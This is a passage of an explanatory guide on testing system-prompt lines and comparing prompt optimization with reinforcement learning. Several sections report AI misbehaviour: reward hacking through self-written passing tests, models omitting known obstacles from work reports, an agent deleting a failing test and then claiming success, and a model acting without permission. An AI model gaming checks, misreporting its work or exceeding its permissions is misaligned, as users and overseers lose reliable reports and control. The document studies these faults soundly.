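One experiment is seldom enough, because an edit can change more than one thing. For example, adding a condition to a line makes it longer and may also remove a conflict. An author who suspects that a persona is causing the problem can also test an unrelated role. If "senior gardener" harms medical answers as much as "senior physician" does, the expert tone is a more likely cause than anything the model associates with doctors.

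Commey's ablation shows which component reduced performance but not why. Qwen passed 21 source questions with guidance that preserved the task's rules and 16 with the full system prompt, so conflict with those rules may explain part of the loss. But the two prompts also differ in other ways, and Llama 3 passed 16 with each.

### Choosing test messages for a new line

For each new line in a system prompt, an author should test messages that might lead the model to apply the line where it doesn't serve its purpose. Such messages might share a word, topic, document type or emotional tone with the messages the line was written for.

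In Commey's example of a shop's assistant, "How do I return a damaged item?" and "How do I return an item I changed my mind about?" use nearly the same words but fall under different policies. If the prompt's writer has just added a line offering free return postage for damaged goods, the second message tests whether the assistant now offers it for unwanted items too.

The following lines and messages are invented.

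| New line | Purpose | Message that shares only surface features | Acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite a source for every medical claim | Let users check health advice | "Write a bedtime story about a bear who becomes a doctor." | A story without citations |
| Ask for the order number before discussing a delivery | Find the right parcel | "Do you deliver to Norway?" | An answer without asking for an order number |
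| Return contact details as JSON | Send data to another program | "Write a friendly email with my phone number at the end." | An ordinary email |
| Speak with the confidence of a senior tax adviser | Avoid needless hedging | "Will Parliament raise this tax next year?" | An answer that admits the uncertainty |

Writing down a line's purpose often exposes bad wording before any testing. If the author has to add a condition to explain why the bear story needs no citations, that condition probably belongs in the prompt. The author should still include a few messages that need the new behaviour, because a model that ignored the line would pass every case in the table.

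Ten such messages are far too few to test a line that could cause serious harm, because they would have only a 40% chance of exposing a fault that affects 5% of similar messages.

The rule is best at finding instructions that the model applies too widely. To find conflicts, the author also has to test the new line with existing lines about the same aspect of the reply, such as its length or format. Because instructions compete for the model's attention, a new one can disturb any other in the prompt, so the author needs to rerun the whole stored set of tests. If the new line adds a persona, the author needs to include factual questions unrelated to the role.

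## OpenAI's Codex: a prompt line for a habit learned in training

A persona in a system prompt normally affects only conversations that contain the prompt. But if a company also trains its model with that prompt, the persona's habits can appear in conversations without the prompt. OpenAI discovered this when its models began to talk about goblins.

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company then checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. After the release, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors.

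OpenAI was not especially alarmed. A rare word can become almost three times as common without most users noticing, and no evaluation score had dropped. But mentions of goblins increased more with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them.

### Tracing the habit to a reward

ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. In the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI told the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made those mentions about 78 times as frequent per reply with the Nerdy prompt as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly across personalities.

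An instruction to be playful explains some strange metaphors, but not why goblins became more common with each release. OpenAI suspected that the cause was the reinforcement learning that taught its models to follow personality prompts. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare practice replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with those words higher.

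That is fairly strong evidence that the reward favoured replies with creatures in them. At least 21 datasets are needed to produce that percentage, and a reward with no such bias would favour the creatures in 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The evidence that the word itself raised the reward is weaker, because a reply with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same replies and scoring them again would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the playfulness.

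### How the habit left the Nerdy prompt

Suppose the model answers a question about a memory leak several times during reinforcement learning, and the best-scoring answer calls the leak a goblin. Training makes that whole answer more likely, including the word "goblin". OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But the model uses the same weights under every prompt, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others.

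OpenAI checked for this by tracking the words during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. To use invented figures, mentions might rise from 1% to 3% of replies with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. Both rates triple, but a reply with the prompt is still 100 times as likely to mention a goblin. The habit could therefore spread to every kind of conversation and still be far more common with the Nerdy prompt.

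OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. It later fine-tunes the model to imitate some of the model's own practice replies. If some of these mention goblins, the model learns to mention goblins more often in its next practice replies. The habit can then grow without any reward for being nerdy. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

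The released version of GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but its replies mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4's did. This fits the loop, although OpenAI has not measured how much of the spread came from recycled replies and how much from the shared weights.

### Three remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt.

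Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes the line, which appeared twice in the prompt. The line barred the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

| Remedy | Cost | When it works | What it reaches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retire the personality | Users lose a style they chose | Once the option is gone | About two thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions | The habit in the weights |
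| Remove the reward and filter the data | An investigation and new training | When a newly trained model is ready | Every product that uses the new model | Models already trained |
| Add a line to Codex's prompt | Extra text in every request, and possible misapplication | With the next request that includes it | Codex | The habit wherever the line is missing |

OpenAI also published a command for users who want the goblins back. It copies GPT-5.5's instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line containing "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. The command can therefore be used for an ablation test. OpenAI's post gives no goblin rates with and without the line, but anyone with Codex could measure them by running a few hundred coding questions both ways. They would first need to check that the deleted lines contain no other instructions.

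A company that calls GPT-5.5 from its own application also goes without the line unless it writes one.

The instruction is also broader than the fault. OpenAI's search found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, but the line covers all animals. It should cause no trouble for a programmer building a fish shop's database, where fish are obviously relevant. A harder test would be a request for three memorable server names, or for sample text for a children's reading app. Animals would be a good choice for either, but a model could easily treat them as not "unambiguously relevant".

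The post also doesn't show that the training fix worked, because it covers no model trained entirely after the change. The decline in GPT-5.4 came from retiring the personality.

### A goblin habit trained on purpose

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the spread under controlled conditions with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had Qwen answer 10,000 varied user messages under a nerdy prompt that also told it to mention a goblin. They kept the replies that complied, including one that brought up the ancient wisdom of the goblins when a user asked for the time in Perth.

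The researchers then trained models to imitate these replies under a system prompt that did not mention goblins. They counted goblins in answers to held-out messages under both the training prompt (matched) and other prompts (unmatched).

The sycophancy training set had 1,000 examples in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and gets praised. In the tests, the user proposes a wrong answer, and the score is the share of replies that agree with it. The training examples never showed the model agreeing with a wrong answer, so any increase in the score means it learned something broader than the examples contained.

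One experiment first trained the habit with no added system prompt, which is the model's default condition. It then trained the same habit under one particular prompt. The figures are averages over three such prompts.

| Habit | Training | Under the stage 2 prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Stage 1 only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Goblins | Stage 2 only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Goblins | Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |
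| Sycophancy | Stage 1 only | 60.5% | 52.3% |
| Sycophancy | Stage 2 only | 67.1% | 46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Both stages | 77.5% | 70.8% |

After stage 2 alone, goblins appeared almost only under the prompt they were trained with. When stage 1 came first, they also appeared in 68.0% of replies under other prompts. Stage 1 had already brought that rate to 46.4%, and stage 2 added 21.6 points even though it had never used those prompts. Sycophancy was much less confined to its own prompt from the start, though some of the 46.1% may be a tendency the models had before any of this training.

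The earlier training stage can matter even when it teaches a different habit. When a model was trained to be sycophantic under a particular prompt, its sycophancy rates under matched and unmatched prompts differed by 20.7 points. The gap shrank to 7.4 points when the model had first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the character a model shows unless asked for another. They propose that this persona influences replies under every prompt, so the effects of training that changes it spread to other prompts, while the effects of training under a very different persona stay local. To test this, they averaged each model's internal activity at the end of 10,000 web texts, once for each system prompt, and measured how far each average lay from the default. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits trained under more distant prompts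 generally spread less. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Habits trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, with Llama mentioning goblins in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under others.

One of the training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Models trained to mention goblins under that prompt alone mostly did so only when it was present, with a gap of 61.9 points between matched and unmatched rates. This conflicts with OpenAI's experience less than it first appears to, because ChatGPT's goblins were also heavily concentrated among Nerdy users, and the rest could have come from recycled replies or from training stages without a persona. The training methods also differed, since the small models imitated replies that all contained a goblin, while OpenAI's models received a reward that tended to favour such replies.

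The paper also tests a way to contain a habit during training. It adds a penalty for changing how the model replies without a system prompt, so the training minimises

task loss + average of D(original model's replies ‖ new model's replies).

The task loss measures how badly the model imitates the examples under the training prompt. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and here it is computed under the default prompt. With the penalty, the rate at which Llama mentioned goblins under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the matched rate was still 64.0%. A company that wants a nerdy persona could use such a penalty to keep that persona out of the rest of its product. But OpenAI would have had to add the penalty before training GPT-5.5, so it can't replace an emergency prompt line.

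### Forbidding a trained habit

A prompt line can fail to suppress behavior learned in training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt during training, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt with an instruction to refuse cut acceptance to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the original model under the same prompt.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems with a loophole. The model could get full marks without a correct solution by supplying its own test function that never reported an error. After training, it used this loophole in 49.8% of replies under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to "resort to reward hacking". The difference was well within the variation between runs, so the prohibition had no detectable effect.

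The model may have been too small to connect the phrase "reward hacking" with what it was doing, and a line naming the trick might have worked better. The goblin line does name the creatures. Still, the result is a good reason to test a prohibition on the trained model instead of assuming that a clear instruction will work. Adding the penalty during training reduced the trick to at most 0.2% of replies under all four prompts tested and kept most of the gain in correct solutions.

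### Obstacles that the model leaves out

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a more serious fault. Its two new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's finding as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An obstacle might be a missing file that stopped the model from finishing part of a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "blocker deception".

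How much this matters to users depends on how common the omissions were. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report in The New Stack that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, and points out that the headline leaves out what Astra was compared with. The doubling could also be from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, which would be very different problems.

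Similar faults occur in ordinary use of coding agents. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted one that it couldn't get to pass, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then reported that it had converted the integration tests.

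Users complain about goblins, but they can't complain about an obstacle they never hear of, so a developer has to plant obstacles in the test tasks. The developer could, for example, remove a file that a task needs and check whether the agent's final report mentions it. The test set should also include tasks with no obstacle and tasks where the agent solves a small problem along the way, because an agent told to report every difficulty might list each mistyped command, and the user could then miss the sentence about the missing file.

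An instruction in Codex's prompt to report obstacles might help, but like the goblin line, it would not reach other companies' agents. OpenAI has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of misreporting. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped plans to release it in October. In tests, the model had sometimes gone ahead without permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Seven weeks after that report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, which had a reporting fault that the company evidently considered manageable.

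### When a prompt line is a sound repair

Some instructions belong in the prompt permanently. When OpenAI's models operate a user's computer, they should ask for confirmation before risky steps such as payments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains the models to follow a confirmation policy but puts the policy in the system message. This lets OpenAI change the policy quickly and lets developers write their own. A bank and a games company may reasonably want different rules, so there is no single policy to train into the models.

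Protecting users' files is different, because hardly anyone wants an agent to overwrite work by accident. OpenAI had relied on extra cautious prompting to prevent this in earlier models. For GPT-5.6 it trained the behaviour instead, hoping to let the models work more independently. The score for avoiding overwrites fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for both avoiding them and completing the task correctly stayed at 0.44. Dropping the prompt may have caused the decline, or it may just reflect a difference between the models. Running GPT-5.6 with the old cautious prompt would help show which explanation is right.

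The goblin line was a reasonable stopgap, as OpenAI's emergency edit for GPT-4o had been. When OpenAI added the line, it already knew the cause and had changed the training, and the fault was mostly harmless. Adding the same line in November 2025 would have been a mistake, because it could have stopped the complaints that led OpenAI to investigate while the reward kept reinforcing mentions of creatures and possibly other habits that nobody was counting.

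A developer that controls the training should therefore keep running the test cases both with and without the line. If the fault becomes rarer without the line in each new model, training is removing it and the line can eventually go. If it doesn't, the line is hiding a cause that remains. Developers need to recheck prompt repairs with new models in any case. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers to reconsider even "be concise", because Astra is already briefer than its predecessors.

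To check whether training rewards leaving obstacles out of reports, OpenAI could repeat the audit that found the goblins. It would compare the rewards for reports written during training on the same unfinished task, some that mention the obstacle and some that don't. If the reports that omit it score higher, a prompt line asking for full reports would be counteracting what training rewards, and the next model would probably need that line too.

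## Automatic prompt revision measured against reinforcement learning

When a program can score a model's replies, a developer can use the scores to improve either the prompt, with a prompt optimizer, or the weights, with reinforcement learning. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its prompt optimizer beat reinforcement learning by up to 19 percentage points, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the model.

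Automatic prompt revision was already a few years old. APE (2022) and OPRO (2023) had a language model propose many instructions and kept the ones that scored highest. DSPy (2023), a framework for programs that call a model several times, collected successful replies and put them in the prompt as examples. Its optimizer MIPROv2 (2024) searched for good combinations of examples and instructions. TextGrad (2024) had a model write criticism of the replies and then revise the prompt to address it.

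### How GEPA revises a prompt

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) also revises prompts by having a model read the failures, but it keeps a pool of different prompts instead of always improving the best one.

1. GEPA runs the starting prompt on every case in a selection set and records the scores.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three training cases. It keeps the model's reasoning and tool calls, the scores, and any written feedback from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message.
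3. A language model reads all this alongside the current prompt and writes a new instruction.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three cases and discards it if the average score hasn't risen.
5. If the score has risen, GEPA runs the new prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget, then returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

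In step 2, GEPA chooses which prompt to revise by looking at scores on individual cases. It drops any prompt if another does at least as well on every case and better on at least one. It then picks at random from the rest, in proportion to the number of cases on which each has the best score. Suppose prompt A passes cases 1, 2 and 3, prompt B passes only case 4, and prompt C passes only cases 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, then picks A three times out of four and B once. An optimizer that always revised the prompt with the highest average would never return to B, although B is the only prompt that passes case 4. On four tasks, GEPA's rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

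When a system has several prompts, GEPA also has an optional merge step that combines prompts from different versions of the system. If one version has improved the prompt for writing search queries and another has improved the prompt for answering, the merged version uses both improved prompts. Merging helped GPT-4.1 Mini slightly. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, it lowered the score on one task from 38.6% to 28.2%, which was worse than with no optimization.

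### Revising a privacy prompt

In PUPA, one of the test tasks, a trusted model rewrites a user's query so that a stronger outside model can help without receiving any private information. The score combines the quality of the final reply with the amount of private information that leaked. Agrawal and colleagues started from a prompt of two short sentences and published several of the later versions.

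| Version | Score during optimization | What the new version added |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 82.3 | |
| First revision | 91.0 | Generalise or leave out names, places, dates and links; identify the underlying task; explain the choices made |
| Second revision | 94.4 | State that a character profile is fictional; replace course codes with general descriptions |
| Third revision | 94.7 | Describe clients and internal pressures generically |

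The first revision brought most of the improvement, mainly by spelling out what "private" covers. GEPA's final prompt scored 94.5 on held-out queries, compared with 78.6 for the original.

The later versions contain oddly specific details. The second revision recommends replacing one particular course code with "an interdisciplinary health minor". GEPA encourages this by instructing the model that writes revisions to include all the "niche and domain specific factual information" it finds. The final prompt contains a person's name, apparently from a training query, as an example of something to remove. A company that runs GEPA on its users' messages should search the resulting prompt for private information before using it.

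The final prompt also bans exact dates and durations from the rewritten request. That is sensible for a letter about a hospital stay, but a user who asks how many days are between 14 February and 3 May would get a useless answer. PUPA's score includes the quality of the reply, so this failure would lower it, but only if the test set contained such a question.

### Learning from scores alone

The reinforcement learning method in the comparison was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average. In the form that Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) give in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, the advantage of answer i is

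A_i = (r_i − r̄)/(σ + ε),

where r_i is the answer's score, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens of an answer with a positive advantage more likely and those of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

If three of 12 answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 12 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GEPA can still use such a question to improve the prompt if the written feedback explains what was missing. But GRPO can improve skills that are hard to put into an instruction, such as judging which line of algebra is worth pursuing.

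### The results and how they were counted

Agrawal and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3 8B. Besides PUPA, they used HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on several Wikipedia articles; HoVer, which requires finding the articles needed to check a claim; IFBench, which tests whether a model follows unusual rules about its output; and two sets of math problems. GRPO had 24,000 training runs on each task.

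| Task | No optimization | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's two best-known results against GRPO come from different tasks. It led by 19 points on HotpotQA, with a budget about 3.5 times smaller than GRPO's. The claim that it needs 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where it found its best prompt after 678 runs. It continued to 3,593 runs because there was no way to tell at 678 that later runs wouldn't find a better prompt. GEPA's lead on IFBench was only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance with 294 test cases.

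The run counts favour GRPO in one respect. GEPA's totals include the runs it used to choose between prompts, which took up most of its budget. GRPO's total of 24,000 includes only training runs, not its regular validation checks.

GRPO scored higher on AIME, with 57 of 150 answers correct against GEPA's 48. The 150 answers came from five attempts at each of 30 problems, so that result is uncertain too. GEPA's leads on HotpotQA and HoVer are much too large to be chance.

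### Whether the comparison was fair

The GRPO runs used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues checked whether this limited GRPO's performance by training all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer, and found a similar gap. This suggests that LoRA does not explain the gap, but the check covered only one task.

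The amount of training is a bigger concern. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs. They report accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update. The weights changed only about 25 times if this refers to the 500 training steps, but far more often if it refers to smaller batches within each step. They tried several learning rates and other settings by hand, but GRPO's gain of one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 runs still looks like the result of weak training.

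GEPA also had more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA had its two largest leads, its feedback listed the relevant articles that the system hadn't yet found, while GRPO received only a score. GEPA's ability to use such feedback is an advantage for developers who have it. But the comparison can't show how much of the lead came from revising text instead of weights, and how much came from knowing which articles were missing. Running GEPA with scores alone would help separate the two effects.

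For a team with about 150 training examples and a modest budget, the comparison is fair, and GEPA looks like the better first choice. It also works on closed models, whose weights the team can't change. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average score over the six tasks by 12.2 points, about twice as much as TextGrad or MIPROv2, at a total cost of $86. The comparison does not show that prompts can match the results of long, well-tuned training.

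### Revising prompts during training

Tiwari and colleagues, who include GEPA's first author, now say that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. They combine the two. After every six weight updates, GEPA revises a group of four or eight prompts for the current model. The next round of reinforcement learning samples answers with all of these prompts, so the advantages reflect differences between prompts as well as between answers.

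On three tasks, combining GEPA with reinforcement learning reached the best score of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps. The saving in total compute is smaller, because GEPA also has to run the model. Curves fitted to the scores suggest that the combination would also level off higher, at 47% instead of 43% on predicting code output and at 25% instead of 17% on a hard version of HoVer.

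At equal scores, the combined method also moved the model's replies up to 70% less far from the original model's than reinforcement learning alone did, by the same divergence measure that Zhao and colleagues used to contain the goblin habit. Tiwari and colleagues then trained the models on a second, hard task, HoVer. The accuracy of the model first trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone fell to nearly zero and stayed there, while the model from the combined method learned the task about as well as the original model. Task-specific instructions can apparently stay in the prompt, where a developer can delete them before the next task.

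Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, obtained similar results with larger models. Their method, which combines prompt revision with reinforcement learning, scored 45.1% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 38.8% for reinforcement learning alone. When they tested each part alone, prompt revision beat reinforcement learning on two of three mathematics tests. On questions that required web searches, partly taken from HotpotQA, reinforcement learning scored 44.2% and prompt revision 34.0%. This is the reverse of GEPA's largest win, which was on a similar kind of task. However, the test had only 64 problems, so the difference could be chance.

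The learned prompts contained some mathematical rules that were slightly false. One gave a formula for the largest number that always divides a certain product, but the formula is only a lower bound. The model still did better with these prompts, so the scores did not reveal the errors. But a mathematician could find and correct them by reading the prompt, which nobody can do with a mistake stored in the weights.

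### RLPE: training a model to write prompts

Reinforcement learning can also train the model that writes the prompts. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, ten records of gpt-oss-20b answering questions. Each record contained the question, the model's reasoning and reply, the verdict, and the correct answer. Qwen wrote a prompt, gpt-oss-20b answered the same ten questions with it, and the share of correct answers was Qwen's reward in GRPO.

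The researchers trained a separate prompt writer for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BBEH (hard reasoning problems) and PlanBench (stacking blocks). They then tested all three on JustLogic, a set of deduction problems not used in training. The table gives the percentage of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered correctly.

| Who or what wrote the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench | JustLogic |
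|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained with RLPE | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0 to 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| TextGrad | Below RLPE | Below RLPE | 51.5 | 58.4 |
| GEPA | Below RLPE | Below RLPE | 50.8 | 65.5 |

The small model wrote better prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on two benchmarks, after training on about 1,000 questions from each benchmark. On JustLogic, which it had not trained on, GEPA beat it by 11 points. JustLogic is the more relevant test for most developers, because the model will not have trained on their tasks either.

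During training, Qwen wrote 12,800 prompts per benchmark, and testing each on ten questions takes 128,000 runs of the other model. Once trained, Qwen needs only ten records to write a new prompt, so the training makes sense for someone who expects to write many prompts for similar tasks.

The trained writer was less useful for other models, even though it saw their records before writing. On Enigmata, its prompts raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the one it had trained with, by 12.3 points on average. They raised the score of GPT-5 nano by 1.2 points and lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B by 1.7 to 3.4 points.

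PlanBench also had a scoring problem, because the version used for training accepted any valid plan, however long. Singhal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 often wrote prompts that made the model put every block on the table and rebuild the stacks from scratch. The researchers call this an exploit, but the instructions they printed told the prompt writers that a plan did not have to be the shortest, so the two models were arguably following instructions. When the researchers switched to a version that accepted only the shortest plans, GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts lost 23 points and RLPE's lost 16. The researchers had worked out what they wanted by reading the prompts, much as participants in the EvalGen study worked out their criteria by grading.

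### When optimization brings no gain

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers, not including GEPA, three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 49% of the 72 runs, the final prompt scored lower than the unoptimized prompt.

The title is misleading because the failures were not spread evenly across the tasks. On one task, which required structured ratings in JSON, all six methods improved the average score, by up to 6.8 points. If all 18 runs on that task succeeded, then about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks lowered the score. Haiku could produce the JSON format but didn't by default, and a prompt can easily fix that. The other tasks accepted ordinary prose, and the best gain on any of them was 1.1 points.

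Zhang and colleagues suggest writing 10 to 20 prompts and trying them on 20 questions before optimizing, then continuing only if the best one gains more than two points. This check separated their one success from their three failures. But even if all the prompts were equally good, the best of 20 would often look more than two points better by chance on so few questions. Anyone who uses the check should test the winning prompt again on new questions.

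Small training sets are part of the problem. Each optimizer in that study had 20 training questions, and scores on those questions exceeded test scores by up to 5.6 points. *MAGE* (2026) reports that with 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every optimizer it tested that revises prompts by reflecting on failures. GEPA's good results mostly came from runs with over 100 training cases and a selection set at least as large.

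A prompt can overfit without copying text from the examples used to tune it. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, 17 revised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the tuning examples and 5.2 on held-out ones. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the tuning examples, three got worse on the held-out ones. But 16 of the 19 final prompts contained no eight-word sequence from the benchmark's examples, so a search for copied text would have missed most of the overfitting.

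Ordinary held-out tests can miss overfitting too. *TextReg* (2026) describes "prompt distributional overfitting", in which a prompt may still do well on new examples from the same source but gets worse on harder or slightly different tasks. Such prompts often grow longer as they collect narrow instructions. If a bank tunes its support prompt on January's messages and holds out a fifth of them, it won't learn how the prompt handles the tax questions that arrive in April. Some of the held-out cases should come from another month or another group of customers.

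### Moving a prompt to another model

Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA generated for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts generated for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Later studies are less encouraging about using tuned prompts on other models. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy on a reasoning test by 1.4% on average. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts that told Qwen3.5 9B to sort the messages in a group chat into separate conversations. Some of these prompts did worse on Gemma 4 12B than the prompt the optimizer had started from.

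The most detailed test, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), ran six optimizers on eight models, with 559 chess puzzles for training and 559 for testing. Four of the models showed no significant gain from any optimizer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9% with prompts made up mostly of worked examples. When another optimizer added worked examples to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, the model's score fell from 31.7% to 23.2%.

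The researchers then tried seven of the optimized prompts on other models. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 combinations and fell in 16. Five of the seven other models scored lower with the prompt that had helped Flash Lite most. The prompt written for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, raised the scores of all seven other models. How much a prompt helps the model it was written for is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help another.

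Lesort and colleagues also checked whether better puzzle solving led to better chess. They had three of the improved models play short games from ten standard positions and used a chess engine to measure how much worse each move was than the best available one. Flash Lite's average loss per move went from 0.56 of a pawn to 0.53, and none of the three improved significantly. Thirty games per prompt may be too few to detect a modest benefit. But a prompt can also improve puzzle solving without improving play, because puzzles always contain a winning trick to find and most positions in a game don't.

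### Default behaviour is harder to score

Each of these benchmarks gives the optimizer something definite to count, such as correct answers or documents found. A general assistant's system prompt also has to set a tone, help the assistant judge when a question is worth asking, and cover rare situations.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) studies something closer to default behaviour, which is how models handle questions that assume something false, such as which vitamin cures leukaemia. A good assistant corrects the false assumption but answers ordinary questions without disputing them. The researchers compared several ways to make models catch false assumptions, including system prompts tuned with GEPA. In almost every case, methods that caught more false assumptions also wrongly corrected more ordinary questions.

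The personal prompt that made Claude doubt the talking donkey had the same fault, measured here on a larger scale. The cause was poor fact-checking. When Gemini 3 Flash checked the assumptions behind questions about cancer, it rejected at least 93% of the false ones but accepted only 13 to 33% of the true ones.

Many benchmarks hide this cost because they contain mostly questions with false assumptions. Wang and colleagues read 100 real questions to chatbots and found false assumptions in about 13. They therefore weighted the two scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5, as

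overall score = 0.13 × (score on false assumptions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions).

With these weights, a prompt that gains a full point on false assumptions is worse overall if it loses more than 0.15 points on ordinary questions. Just asking the model to answer scored highest, ahead of the GEPA prompts, including those tuned on both kinds of question. A medical service might reasonably choose different weights, since a patient who believes in a vitamin cure could refuse treatment, while an unnecessary correction is mostly annoying. The prompt's author has to build those weights into the score before running an optimizer.

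One of the prompts from Singhal and colleagues has a more obvious problem. During training on BBEH, the prompt writer forbade the model to use words such as "probably" or "I think" and told it to assume that every problem was solvable. The benchmark gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, so the ban doesn't lower the score there and may stop the model from giving up early. But even the fully trained writer's prompts led to correct answers only 27.5% of the time. An assistant with such a prompt could sound certain in all its replies to hard questions even if most of them were wrong.

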